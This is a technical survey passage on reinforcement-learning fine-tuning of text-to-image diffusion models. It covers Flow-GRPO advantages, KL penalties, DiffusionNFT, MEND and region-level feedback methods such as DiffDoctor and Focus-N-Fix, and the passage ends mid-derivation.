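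This makes small scoring errors important. Suppose the predictor overrates the worst image in each group by 0.04. In the second group, that image's score rises from 0.70 to 0.74, making it the best of the four. Its advantage changes from −1.34 to 1.34, so the update makes the image more likely instead of less likely. In the first group, the same error changes the worst image's advantage only from −1.34 to −1.28. A predictor can be accurate enough to separate good images from bad ones and still give a nearly random signal once all the images for a prompt are similar.

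The formula in Liu and colleagues' paper divides by the group's own spread. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, report that the Flow-GRPO code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, plus a tiny constant. If the two groups above formed one batch, the results would be:

| Scores in the group | Advantages using the group's spread | Advantages using the batch's spread |
|---|---|---|
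| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.57, −0.52, 0.52, 1.57 |
| 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.08, −0.03, 0.03, 0.08 |

The close scores now have little effect on the update, so an error among them does much less harm. But this works only if some other scores in the batch differ widely. If every score lies between 0.70 and 0.73, dividing by the batch's spread magnifies the small differences again.

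### Giving each step its own reward

Flow-GRPO applies an image's advantage to all of its denoising steps, including those that made the image worse. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate reward for each step. It completes every partly denoised image with the ordinary deterministic sampler and scores the result. If the completed image scores 0.40 from the point before a step and 0.46 from the point after it, the step's reward is 0.06.

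They used these rewards to examine Flow-GRPO's noise setting and found that nearly all the late steps had negative rewards. They attribute this to the setting adding too much noise late in the process, so they adjusted the noise separately for each step. The method has to finish generating and then score many extra pictures, and each step's reward contains the errors of two scores.

### The KL penalty

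The update so far contains nothing to keep the generator close to the original model. Flow-GRPO adds a KL penalty for this. KL divergence is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The generator and a frozen copy of the original both give a Gaussian for each step, with the same noise size, so only the difference between their means matters:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

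Here $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the direction the original model predicts, so the penalty is the squared difference between the new and old predictions, multiplied by a weight that depends on the step. Training maximises the clipped term minus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, averaged over all images and steps. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 for the tasks scored by an object detector or text-reading software and to 0.01 for PickScore.

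Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each reward with and without the penalty. GenEval uses an object detector to test whether images contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. DeQA is a model that rates technical image quality.

| Reward used in training | KL penalty | Result on the trained task | DeQA quality | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
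| Object detector | No | GenEval 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Object detector | Yes | GenEval 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text-reading software | No | Text 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text-reading software | Yes | Text 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | PickScore 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | PickScore 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the first two rewards, the penalty preserved image quality and had almost no effect on performance at the trained task. With PickScore, quality held up even without the penalty, perhaps because PickScore rewards much the same things as the quality measures. But in that run, different random starts led to nearly identical pictures, which none of the measures in the table can detect. The measures are also all automatic, so the table does not show what people would have thought of the pictures.

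Black and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and cited earlier evidence that the penalty might help no more than stopping training early. Liu and colleagues disagree. In their experiments, training with the penalty took longer but eventually reached about the same reward as training without it, and the images stayed good. They still saw reward hacking on occasional prompts.

A KL penalty also preserves the original model's mistakes. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined the released Flow-GRPO generators trained on the GenEval reward. When asked for "a purple bear", the original model draws a purple toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear and therefore rejects. The generator trained with the penalty kept drawing toys, while the one trained without it drew an animal and passed every time. But all images from the generator trained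 without the penalty had the same pale background, and its success rate fell by more than ten percentage points on ten of the 553 prompts, compared with one prompt for the generator trained with the penalty.

### DiffusionNFT: training on finished images

Flow-GRPO has to add noise to the sampler and store every step. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both by going back to ordinary flow training, but with images the generator made itself. Each image's score determines whether training moves the network towards that image or away from it.

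First, they turn each raw score into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac12+\frac12\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{r_{\text{raw}}-\text{group mean}}{Z},-1,1\right).$$

$Z$ is a scale factor, such as the spread of scores over all prompts. With $Z=0.4$, the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The loss is

$$L = r\,\|v_\theta^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v_\theta^--v\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the true direction from the image to the added noise, and

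$$v_\theta^+=(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}+\beta v_\theta,\qquad v_\theta^-=(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}}-\beta v_\theta.$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the version of the generator that made the image. The $\beta$ in this formula sets the strength of the update and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

The formula is simplest with $\beta=1$. Then $v_\theta^+$ is the new prediction, and $v_\theta^-$ is its reflection through the old one. Suppose that for one number the old prediction was 1.0 and the true direction is 1.2. If the image has a weight of 1, the loss is lowest when the new prediction is 1.2. With a weight of 0, it is lowest when the reflection is 1.2, which puts the new prediction at 0.8. A weight of 0.5 leaves the prediction at 1.0, and a weight of 0.875 moves it to 1.15.

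Zheng and colleagues found the second part of the loss essential. When they removed it and trained only towards the good images, the rewards collapsed almost at once. They also had to let the version of the model that generated images lag behind the version being trained. When they replaced it completely with the newly trained version after every round, the scores rose quickly at first, but training then became unstable.

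DiffusionNFT works with any sampler and needs only the finished images and their scores. In direct comparisons on single rewards, it was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. On GenEval it reached 0.98 within about 1,000 rounds, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. It also started from a lower score because it does not use classifier-free guidance, the usual technique of making each prediction both with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference. The original model scores 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average direction over a longer stretch of the path.

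### MEND and Flow-GRPO on the same predictor

MEND, which Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, published in October 2026, lies between these methods and reward backpropagation. It uses the gradient of the predictor's score, but it checks whether each change is worth making:

1. Generate 24 images for a prompt and score them.
2. Leave the best images, roughly the top quarter, as they are.
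3. For each of the others, try three small changes of different sizes in the direction that should raise the score, and score the results.
4. Keep the best change if the score rises by more than $d^2/(2\tau)$, where $d$ is the size of the change and $\tau$ sets the price of distance. Gains beyond the level of the best images do not count.
5. Train the generator to shift its prediction by the accepted change, and to leave its prediction alone for the other images.

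Saini and colleagues compared MEND with the Flow-GRPO generator trained on PickScore. MEND used 100 updates and Flow-GRPO about 4,000. On 1,000 test images, the average PickScore was 22.35 for the original model, 23.52 for Flow-GRPO and 23.70 for MEND. MEND was also ahead on four of the other five automatic measures.

MEND's lead on PickScore is small, and the 95% intervals overlap, at 23.48–23.91 for MEND and 23.29–23.73 for Flow-GRPO. Images from both generators were equally far from the original generator's on average, at 0.313 on a measure of visual similarity. But MEND's images for the same prompt varied less, with an average difference of 0.144, compared with 0.202 for Flow-GRPO and 0.325 for the original. MEND also wrote text less accurately, scoring 0.53 against 0.68.

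The speed advantage is more convincing, since the MEND run took only ten GPU-hours. But the 40-to-1 ratio in updates does not measure the difference in compute, because each MEND update also requires gradients and up to three extra scores per image. The two runs also differed in their use of guidance. MEND, like ReFL, works only with a predictor that supplies a usable gradient.

MEND's check uses the same predictor that MEND trains on, so it does not protect against that predictor's mistakes. Saini and colleagues showed this with the LAION aesthetic predictor. Over 200 updates, the aesthetic score rose from 5.2 to 9.7, close to the top of the raters' ten-point scale, while the average PickScore fell from 20.6 to 18.4. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 0.239 to 0.099.

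### New abilities or better odds

A generator's average score can rise because it has learned to draw something it could not draw before, or because it now produces on the first try what it used to produce on one try in ten. Zhang and Liu's study, published in November 2026, distinguishes between these two explanations for Flow-GRPO. Its reward comes from an object detector rather than a predictor fitted to human preferences, but the detector has the advantage of marking images as clearly right or wrong.

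The original and trained models each generated 32 images per prompt for 553 GenEval prompts that had not appeared in training, using the same starting noise for both models. These images were then used to calculate how many attempts the original model would need, on average, to be as likely to produce at least one correct image as the trained model is in a single attempt.

| Skill | Original, one image | Original, any of 32 | Trained, one image | Original images needed to match |
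|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 5 |
| Colours of two objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 69% | 94% | More than 128 |

For the first four skills, training mainly made the model more reliable, since the original could already draw nearly everything in the prompts. But for spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, the original failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 prompts, and the trained model got them right 93% of the time.

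Group advantages explain the first result more easily than the second. If each image has a 2% chance of success, all 24 images in a group fail 62% of the time. The group then contains no example of the right arrangement for the update to reinforce. The generator also can't search more widely, because the noise level is fixed. Zhang and Liu's explanation is that all prompts share the same network. The original generator often ignores words like "left of", so successes on some prompts can correct this error on others. Black and colleagues saw a similar effect with a reward from a vision-language model. Their original generator never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", but its images for that prompt improved when they also trained it on other animals and activities.

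To see what changed first during training, Zhang and Liu trained a generator only on spatial relations. After 26,000 images, generating one picture with it was only as good as generating two or three with the original, and it had barely improved on prompts that the original had never solved. After 78,000 images, it succeeded on 45% of attempts at those prompts if both objects had appeared in training, but on only 14% if neither had. These figures come from a single run.

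Where training only makes good images more likely, a user can get much the same benefit by generating several images and keeping the best. Using the same detector to choose the best of eight images from the original model recovered 90% of the gain on the other five skills but only 41% on spatial relations. Training saves the user from generating extra images, but it also reduces variety. The average difference between images for the same prompt fell by a third, and by more for spatial relations, where the trained model tends to repeat one layout.

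The detector that supplied the reward also scored the results, and no people checked them. It is also unclear how the findings apply to a predictor such as PickScore, which has no pass mark to show when a generator has learned something new.

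## Rich Human Feedback and DiffDoctor: marking the faulty part of an image

A whole-image score doesn't show which part of a picture is faulty. Flow-GRPO applies an image's advantage to every part of it. If a portrait with a well-drawn face and a six-fingered hand scores below its group's average, the update makes both the face and the hand less likely. Training also improves hands only if extra fingers lower the score, and often they don't. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training with existing predictors did little to suppress artifacts.

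A single score also mixes different kinds of fault. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a beautiful picture that ignores its prompt can get the same score as a faithful one with unrealistic details. Several teams have therefore asked people to mark the faulty region of the image.

### How raters marked 18,000 images

Liang, He and colleagues, in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), took about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, the collection of human comparisons behind PickScore. Most were photorealistic. By their estimate, only about 10% of the images in Pick-a-Pic are free of artifacts. For each image, a rater did three things:

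1. Click on every place that looked implausible, such as a distorted hand or garbled lettering, and, with a second kind of point, on every place that contradicted the prompt.
2. Click on the words in the prompt that the image got wrong.
3. Rate the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

Each click stood for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, or about 26 pixels in an image 512 pixels high. According to the supplement to *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, points are much faster to place than boxes. Even so, the 27 trained raters needed about 3,000 hours. With three raters per image, that is a little over three minutes per rater per image.

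To combine the three raters' judgements, Liang and colleagues made a map for each rater, with a value of 1 for every pixel inside that rater's discs and 0 for every other pixel, and averaged the three maps. A pixel that two of the three raters covered gets 0.67. They also averaged the raters' scores and decided by majority vote which words were wrong. The three raters' scores were within one point of each other on about 85% of the images.

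### One predictor with three kinds of output

The predictor cuts the image into patches and processes them together with the words of the prompt, so its representation of each depends on the other. Three small networks, called prediction heads, use these shared representations to produce the outputs. One draws heatmaps, one gives scores, and one repeats the prompt with a tag after each word that the image doesn't match. If the prompt asks for a yellow cat and the cat is black, the tag follows "yellow".

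The loss is a weighted sum with one term for each head:

$$L = w_h\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}(\hat H_p-H_p)^2 + w_s\,(\hat s-s)^2 + w_k\,L_{\text{words}}.$$

Here $H_p$ is the raters' heatmap value at pixel $p$, $N$ is the number of pixels, $s$ is the raters' average score, and the hats mark predictions. $L_{\text{words}}$ is the negative log-probability of the correctly tagged prompt.

Rich Human Feedback uses the same heatmap head for implausible and misaligned regions, so it puts the name of the desired output before the prompt. For implausible regions, the correlation with the raters' heatmaps was 0.56 with this method and 0.43 with a separate head for each of the seven outputs.

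| Output | Agreement with raters on the test set |
|---|---|
| Plausibility score | Correlation 0.69 |
| Aesthetics score | Correlation 0.60 |
| Overall score | Correlation 0.58 |
| Score for match to the prompt | Correlation 0.47 |
| Heatmap of implausible regions | Correlation 0.56 |
| Heatmap of misaligned regions | Correlation 0.21 |
| Wrong words in the prompt | Found 34% of them; 61% of those tagged were wrong |

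PickScore's correlation with the plausibility ratings was only 0.01. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because PickScore's developers trained it on choices between images for the same prompt, and this test compares images across prompts. But a correlation so close to zero is also consistent with the suspicion that bent limbs have little effect on whole-image predictors' scores.

### Filtering, guidance and repainting

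Liang and colleagues tried three uses for the predictor, none of which involved policy-gradient reinforcement learning or reward backpropagation. They named reinforcement learning on the heatmaps as future work.

For filtering, Rich Human Feedback used Muse, a Google generator that is not a diffusion model, to draw eight images for each of 12,564 prompts. It kept the image with the highest plausibility score for each prompt if that score passed 0.8, then trained Muse further on the kept images. Six people compared the new Muse with the old one on 100 other prompts without knowing which was which. They found the new version more plausible in 52% of cases and less plausible in 17%. This is good evidence for the plausibility score, but the experiment did not use the heatmaps.

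Guidance uses the gradient of a predicted score to adjust the unfinished picture at each denoising step so that it scores higher, without changing the generator's parameters. Liang and colleagues used the aesthetics score for this. *DIAMOND* (2026) applies a related idea to artifacts, correcting the picture during denoising when a detector finds a state likely to produce one.

Repainting does use the heatmap. The researchers made a mask from every pixel above a threshold, enlarged it slightly, and had Muse fill it in several times. They kept the version with the highest plausibility score. They showed example pictures for both guidance and repainting but did not report human votes on either method. *ArtiFix* (2026) locates and repaints faults in generated video in a similar way. Repainting fixes individual pictures but does not change the generator, which will keep making the same mistakes.

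### DiffDoctor: a detector that flagged every hand

*DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used heatmaps to train the generator itself. This first required a detector that scores each pixel from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong to an artifact. When the team trained one on RichHF-18K, the dataset of Liang and colleagues, it flagged nearly every face and limb, including correct ones.

They blame an imbalance in the training data. The images came from older generators that rarely drew a hand properly, so a detector can do well in training by treating every hand as faulty. The raters may have made this worse. The supplement to *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* reports that they marked more faces and hands than necessary, though it describes the problem in the final data as minor. The mistake doesn't show up on the test set, which has the same imbalance. Of its 995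 images, 926 contain marked artifacts, so a detector that flagged every image would be right 93% of the time.

Wang and colleagues corrected the balance in several steps:

1. They added real photographs, which they could label as free of artifacts without asking anyone.
2. They sorted generated images into categories with a vision-language model and looked for categories where the detector's average output was unusually high or low.
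3. They had a language model write new prompts for those categories and strong generators draw them, which produced correct hands as well as faulty ones.
4. People carefully marked about 2,000 of these images, chosen because the detector had given them extreme values.
5. The detector labelled the remaining images itself and trained on its own labels together with the human ones, over several rounds.

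DiffDoctor also shrank some of the images that the detector classified as clean and padded them back to full size. This turned correct close-ups of faces into examples of small, correct faces, which the earlier data lacked.

The final detector was trained on more than a million images, only a small fraction of them marked by people. Those human marks seem to have helped out of proportion to their number. On the team's own test images, the mean squared error was 1.60% with the earlier data alone and 1.17% after adding photographs. Adding the 2,000 hard cases cut it to 0.50%, and adding the million self-labelled images cut it to 0.34%. Over the whole process, a measure of false alarms fell by two thirds, while a measure of missed artifacts hardly changed.

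### Training a generator from a map

DiffDoctor uses reward backpropagation. The generator makes an image, the detector turns it into a map, and training lowers the values in that map. With $C_p$ as the detector's output at pixel $p$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pixel}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p:\;C_p>0.1} C_p,$$

where $N$ is now the number of pixels above 0.1. Suppose a fused finger covers 1% of the image with values of 0.8, and all other pixels have 0.02. An average over the whole image would be 0.028, and about 70% of that would come from pixels with nothing wrong. With the threshold, the loss is 0.8 and all of it comes from the finger.

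The gradient reaches only the last quarter of the denoising steps. As in ReFL, the researchers could add the generator's ordinary loss on real images, here with a weight of 0.25, to slow the generator's drift. Training used 3,000 prompts, and the only training images were the real ones in this optional loss.

DiffDoctor trained three generators and counted how often the detector found an artifact in images for 100 new prompts. It also showed pairs of images from before and after training to 24 people.

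| Generator | Images flagged before | Images flagged after | Votes for trained version: fewer artifacts | Votes for trained version: general quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 82.7% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 51.1% |
| SDXL | 55.3% | 27.5% | 68.2% | 48.1% |
| Kolors | 65.3% | 29.3% | 61.0% | 50.8% |

People did see fewer artifacts and found the general quality unchanged, but the improvement they saw looks smaller than the detector's figures suggest. The same detector supplied the training signal and counted the artifacts, so some of the drop may reflect images that suit the detector rather than better hands. By this detector's count, reward backpropagation with HPSv2, a whole-image predictor, barely changed FLUX.1 Schnell (80.7% flagged) and made SDXL much worse (81.2%).

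### Blurring and removing what the detector flags

The loss penalises faulty pixels but does not reward the generator for drawing anything, so a picture of a blank wall would incur no penalty. The generator can therefore lower its loss without learning to draw better hands, and Wang and colleagues saw this happen in several ways.

When DiffDoctor trained FLUX.1 Schnell with the detector that flagged every hand, the images collapsed into blur and the average ImageReward score fell from 1.18 to −0.88. With the improved detector, the score stayed at 1.18. DiffDoctor explains that the poor detector heavily penalised almost every image, whether or not it had a fault, and blur was one of the few ways to avoid the penalty.

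A better detector only delays the problem. After three passes through the prompts, the images had fewer artifacts and still looked good. After ten, they were unnaturally smooth unless training included the loss on real images. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report that quality had declined by the thirtieth pass even with this loss. They also note that the ImageReward score rose abnormally as the images collapsed, so a second predictor may not reveal the damage.

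The first version also describes a clearer case of avoidance. After training, the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 removed the artifacts from one picture by leaving out the man's right hand. Wang and colleagues suggest that this generator draws good hands so rarely that images with fewer hands get the lowest penalties. FLUX.1 already draws good hands some of the time, so training can make them more common, much as Flow-GRPO did for simple prompts in Zhang and Liu's study.

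### Focus-N-Fix: protecting the rest of the picture

DiffDoctor's map shows which pixels to change, but its loss doesn't require the others to stay the same. *Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha and colleagues, 2025) adds this requirement to DRaFT, so it also uses reward backpropagation.

For each prompt, the original generator and the one in training start from the same noise and produce the images $I_0$ and $I$. The predictor of Liang and colleagues draws a heatmap for $I_0$, which a threshold turns into a mask $M$ with 1 for faulty pixels and 0 elsewhere. Training then maximises

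$$r(I,c)-\lambda\,\|(1-M)\odot(I_0-I)\|,$$

where $r$ is the predictor's plausibility score for the whole image, $c$ is the prompt and $\odot$ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the update changes one value outside the mask by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the penalty is $0.5\lambda$. The same changes inside the mask cost nothing. The mask thus doesn't tell the generator how to repair the region. It makes repairs cheaper there than anywhere else. After training, the generator needs no heatmap to make new images.

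The first figure in the Focus-N-Fix paper shows a stop sign whose predicted score was 0.66 for the original, 0.84 after ordinary DRaFT and 0.92 after Focus-N-Fix. These scores cover only one example and come from the predictor that guided the training, so they are weak evidence of whether people would agree. The more informative human evaluation used 100 prompts for artifacts and another 100 that didn't ask for sexualised images but led Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce them. Eleven people per prompt compared each method's image with the original generator's, and gave 1 if they preferred the new image, 0 if the two were comparable and −1 if they preferred the old one.

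| Trained to reduce | Method | Less sexualised | Fewer artifacts | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | DRaFT | – | 0.207 | 0.012 |
| Artifacts | Focus-N-Fix | – | 0.294 | 0.100 |
| Sexualised content | DRaFT | 0.361 | −0.097 | −0.146 |
| Sexualised content | Focus-N-Fix | 0.479 | 0.042 | 0.004 |

Focus-N-Fix did better on every measure. When the target was sexualised content, it also avoided the damage that DRaFT did to anatomy and to the match with the prompt, without any new marks or ratings from people. For that target, Xing and colleagues replaced the heatmap with a map of the pixels that most affected a classifier's output, so the method does not depend on human marks.

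The researchers chose the artifact prompts because the original generator had visibly failed on them, so the gain on ordinary prompts is probably smaller. The human raters compared each method only with the original generator, never DRaFT directly with Focus-N-Fix. None of the methods in the comparison penalised changes across the whole image, so the scores don't show how much of the benefit came from the mask and how much from staying close to the original image.

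Confining the changes can also reduce the gain in reward. On SDXL, DRaFT raised the safety classifier's score by 0.33, while Focus-N-Fix raised it by 0.21. But DRaFT altered the images twice as much on a measure of visual difference (0.66 against 0.33). Its images also matched the prompt slightly less well than before, while those from Focus-N-Fix matched it slightly better.

### Heatmaps in group-based reinforcement learning

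A policy-gradient method can use regional feedback by giving each part of the image its own advantage. *Pixel-wise RL on Diffusion Models* (2024) proposed this for DDPO. The method multiplies the gradient of each pixel's log-probability by that pixel's reward, so a bad hand no longer affects the update to the face. Many generators denoise a coarser grid of numbers, the latent grid, and decode it into pixels at the end, so the method shrinks the reward map to the size of that grid.

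Guo and colleagues extended Flow-GRPO in the same direction using a new predictor called ImageDoctor, a vision-language model fitted to RichHF-18K. It names suspicious regions, writes an analysis, and then gives four scores and two heatmaps. Its scores have an average correlation of 0.74 with the raters' scores, compared with 0.59 for Liang and colleagues' predictor. Most of the gain is in judging how well the image matches the prompt, where the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.81. The heatmaps improved only from 0.56 to 0.57 for implausible regions and from 0.21 to 0.23 for misaligned ones.

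The training method DenseFlow-GRPO adds a local reward to the image's overall score at every location, then computes the advantage separately for each location across the group. Suppose four portraits all score 0.5 overall, but one has a bad hand that lowers the local reward there to 0.1. At the hand's location, the four advantages are −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58. At the faces, all four rewards are equal and the advantages are zero, so the update changes the hand but not the faces. Ordinary Flow-GRPO would have learned nothing from this group because the four overall scores are equal.

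Guo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in this way. Its average ImageReward score was 0.82 before training, 1.03 after Flow-GRPO with ImageDoctor's scores alone, and 1.10 after DenseFlow-GRPO. Two other automatic measures also rose, but no human raters judged the images.

The cause of the gain is also in some doubt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, examined the public training code and found that it differs from the published formula. The code computes one advantage $A$ for the whole image and multiplies the update at each location by $1-H$, where $H$ is the heatmap value. This makes sense for a good image, because the update reinforces the faulty part less than the rest, but in a bad image it also penalizes the faulty part less, when it should penalize it more. With $A=-1$, a flawless face with $H=0$ gets the full penalty of −1, while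 a mangled hand with $H=0.9$ gets only −0.1.

ImageDoctor also seems to have inherited the imbalance that Wang and colleagues found in RichHF-18K. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which its heatmaps highlight correct faces and hands. Its F1 score, which combines missed images and false alarms, was 0.95 for identifying which RichHF-18K test images contain artifacts. Flagging every image would score about 0.96.

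Zhang and colleagues built a dataset by having 112 people draw boxes around the faults in 30,096 images from four newer generators and describe each fault in a few words. The AI model Gemini 3 Pro then rated each fault's importance from 1 to 100. Their method, BoxFlow-GRPO, starts from a whole-image score and, inside each box that their detector predicts, subtracts a penalty proportional to the fault's importance. It then computes a separate advantage for each location.

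The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev using the same whole-image predictor, both with and without the boxes. Without the boxes, the generator drifted towards illustration, and a classifier's estimate of how likely its images were to be real photographs fell by 29%. With the boxes, this estimate rose by 8%, and four other automatic scores rose by 0.1% to 3.4%. These gains are small, and again no people compared the trained generators. The researchers had also tried three settings for the penalties and kept the only one that improved all five scores.

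Any method that compares images location by location has another problem. In the example of the four portraits, the other three might have sky or a sleeve where the first has its bad hand. The update would then reinforce the sky or sleeve only because it isn't a bad hand. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, avoid this when training generators to write text. If a prompt specifies a sign and a subtitle, they compare all the signs in the group with each other and all the subtitles with each other, wherever they appear. They then apply each result to the pixels containing that text. In the early denoising steps, when the layout is still undecided, they rely mainly on a score for all the text in the image, then gradually shift to the scores for each piece of text.

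*ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) uses no regional marks and distributes an image's advantage according to how strongly each area affects a whole-image score. This is much cheaper than collecting marks, but the areas that most affect the score may not be where people see a fault. If extra fingers don't affect the predictor's score, its gradient won't point to them.

### People disagree about where a fault is

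All these methods need the marks to be in the right place. Discs of a fixed size often spill over onto faultless pixels or cover only part of a fault, which is why Wang and colleagues refused to test their detector on the RichHF-18K marks. Boxes follow the size of the fault, but people draw them differently. Zhang and colleagues had 16 new people re-mark the test images and counted two boxes as a match if their overlap was at least half of their combined area. Only 28% of the boxes for artifacts and 41% of those for misalignments had a match. Even when the overlap only had to be a tenth of the combined area, 46% and 56% did. People agreed much better on whether an image contained any artifact, with an F1 score of 0.79.

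Zhang and colleagues' detector matched 26% of the artifact boxes, almost as many as a second group of people did. The low figures for predicted regions may therefore reflect faults that have no clear edge, such as an impossible pose, rather than poor predictors. A rough location may be enough for training if it separates the hand from the face, but it is a weak basis for precise per-pixel rewards.

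People also overlook some faults, so training a detector on their marks penalizes it for finding those faults. *ArtiFix* reduces this effect by weighting unmarked pixels in a marked video frame at 0.3 in the loss, compared with 1 for marked pixels.

### Missing objects have no pixels to mark

If the prompt asks for a cat and a dog and the image shows only a cat, there is no faulty region to click on. The instructions for RichHF-18K told raters to click on the word "dog" and leave the image unmarked, and to do the same with the relevant word when the number or position of objects was wrong. The heatmap for such an image can therefore be empty even though the image fails its prompt, and a method that only lowers the values in a heatmap then has nothing to correct. Liang and colleagues call the labelling of absent objects ambiguous and say noise in these marks may be one reason the misalignment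 heatmaps are poor. Xing and colleagues expect Focus-N-Fix to work for only some mismatches with the prompt. For style and aesthetics, which concern the whole picture, they suggest a mask that covers the entire image, which turns their method back into ordinary DRaFT.

Zhang and colleagues asked their raters to draw a box even when an object was missing from the image. The boxes for misalignments are on average almost ten times as large as those for artifacts, so they are much less precise about where to make a change. To keep these large boxes from dominating the training, the researchers had to reduce the penalty for misalignments to a tenth of the penalty for artifacts.

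Hu and colleagues handle missing words more precisely. They give a score of zero to a word that the generator left out, and use the other images in the group to infer where it should have been. This works only if some of those images contain the word.

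## PrefPaint and OneReward: judging what fills a mask

A mask can also mark a blank region, rather than a fault, for the generator to fill so that it fits the rest of the picture. This is usually called inpainting, or outpainting if the blank lies beyond the picture's original edge. PrefPaint (2024) and OneReward (2025) both train a generator to do this using a predictor fitted to human judgements, but they handle the predictor's limited accuracy differently.

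### One hole, many good fillings

Training examples for inpainting are easy to make. One can hide part of a photograph, have the generator fill it, and compare the result with the hidden pixels. However, the original is only one of many good ways to fill the gap.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say they used human ratings in *PrefPaint* because a reward for closeness to the original can favour a blend of the possible pictures over any sensible one. Suppose the blank region of a street photograph could contain either a dark car or empty road. In half of such photographs a certain pixel has a brightness of 0.2, because of the car, and in the other half it has 0.8, because the road is empty. A generator that always draws the car, or always the empty road, has an average squared error of 0.18 at that pixel. One that draws 0.5 has an error of only 0.09, even though it produces a half-transparent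 car that nobody would accept.

Huang and Zhou (2026) still use the original image as the standard. In *Image AID via continuous-time reinforcement learning*, they train a small guidance module to reduce the squared distance from the original, in both the visible and the hidden region. They criticise PrefPaint for depending on subjective supervision. Comparison with the original does avoid the raters' biases, but it also brings back the problem of the half-transparent car. Their method limits this problem by penalising strong guidance, which keeps the fills close to what the unmodified generator would produce.

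The original image is a better guide when the task is to remove something. *RePainter* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removes watermarks and price tags from product photographs, and its reward includes pixel accuracy in the filled region. The area behind a price tag is often plain background, so good fills differ much less.

### PrefPaint's 51,000 rated fills

Liu and colleagues took 17,000 images from four public datasets and removed parts of them in two ways. For outpainting, they kept only a small square or a vertical strip 35% to 40% as wide as the image. For the other holes, they estimated the depth of the scene, simulated moving the camera, and left blank whatever the camera could not have seen from its original position. Runway's inpainting version of Stable Diffusion then filled each image three times, which gave 51,000 results.

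Raters gave each result three scores of up to 7, for structure (whether the scene made sense), texture (whether the textures looked right) and overall impression. The final rating weights these at 15%, 15% and 70%, so scores of 6, 4 and 3 become 3.6. In the rating guide, a marble floor that blocks the front of a washing machine gets 0 for structure, and a dog with two heads counts as a failure of texture. Most fills were mediocre, with average ratings between 2.3 and 3.5 depending on the dataset and the type of hole.

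The predictor is a CLIP image network with a small network on top, trained to output the rating as a number. As with ImageReward, freezing 70% of the layers worked best. Its preference accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 74.5% for a version that treated the ratings as separate classes.

Liu and colleagues trained the Runway generator with a policy-gradient method much like DDPO, plus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Their main addition was to weight each image's update according to how reliable its score is.

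### An upper bound on the predictor's error

Most of the predictor serves to turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, written $z$. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is $z^\top\hat\psi$, where $\hat\psi$ is the list of fitted weights. If $Z$ holds the features of all the labelled images and $y$ their ratings, the best fit is

$$\hat\psi = V^{-1}Z^\top y,\qquad V = Z^\top Z+\lambda I.$$

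The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $V$ records how much labelled data there is in each direction of the feature space.

Now suppose that there is an ideal list of weights, $\psi^*$, and that each rating equals the ideal score plus some noise $\zeta$. The fitted weights then differ from the ideal ones for two reasons, the noise and the shrinking effect of $\lambda$:

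$$\hat\psi-\psi^* = V^{-1}Z^\top\zeta-\lambda V^{-1}\psi^*.$$

Multiplying by $z$ gives the error in one image's score. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, then separates the part that depends on the image from the part that doesn't:

$$|z^\top\hat\psi-z^\top\psi^*|\le C\,d(z),\qquad d(z)=\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}.$$

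With probability at least $1-\delta$, the inequality holds for

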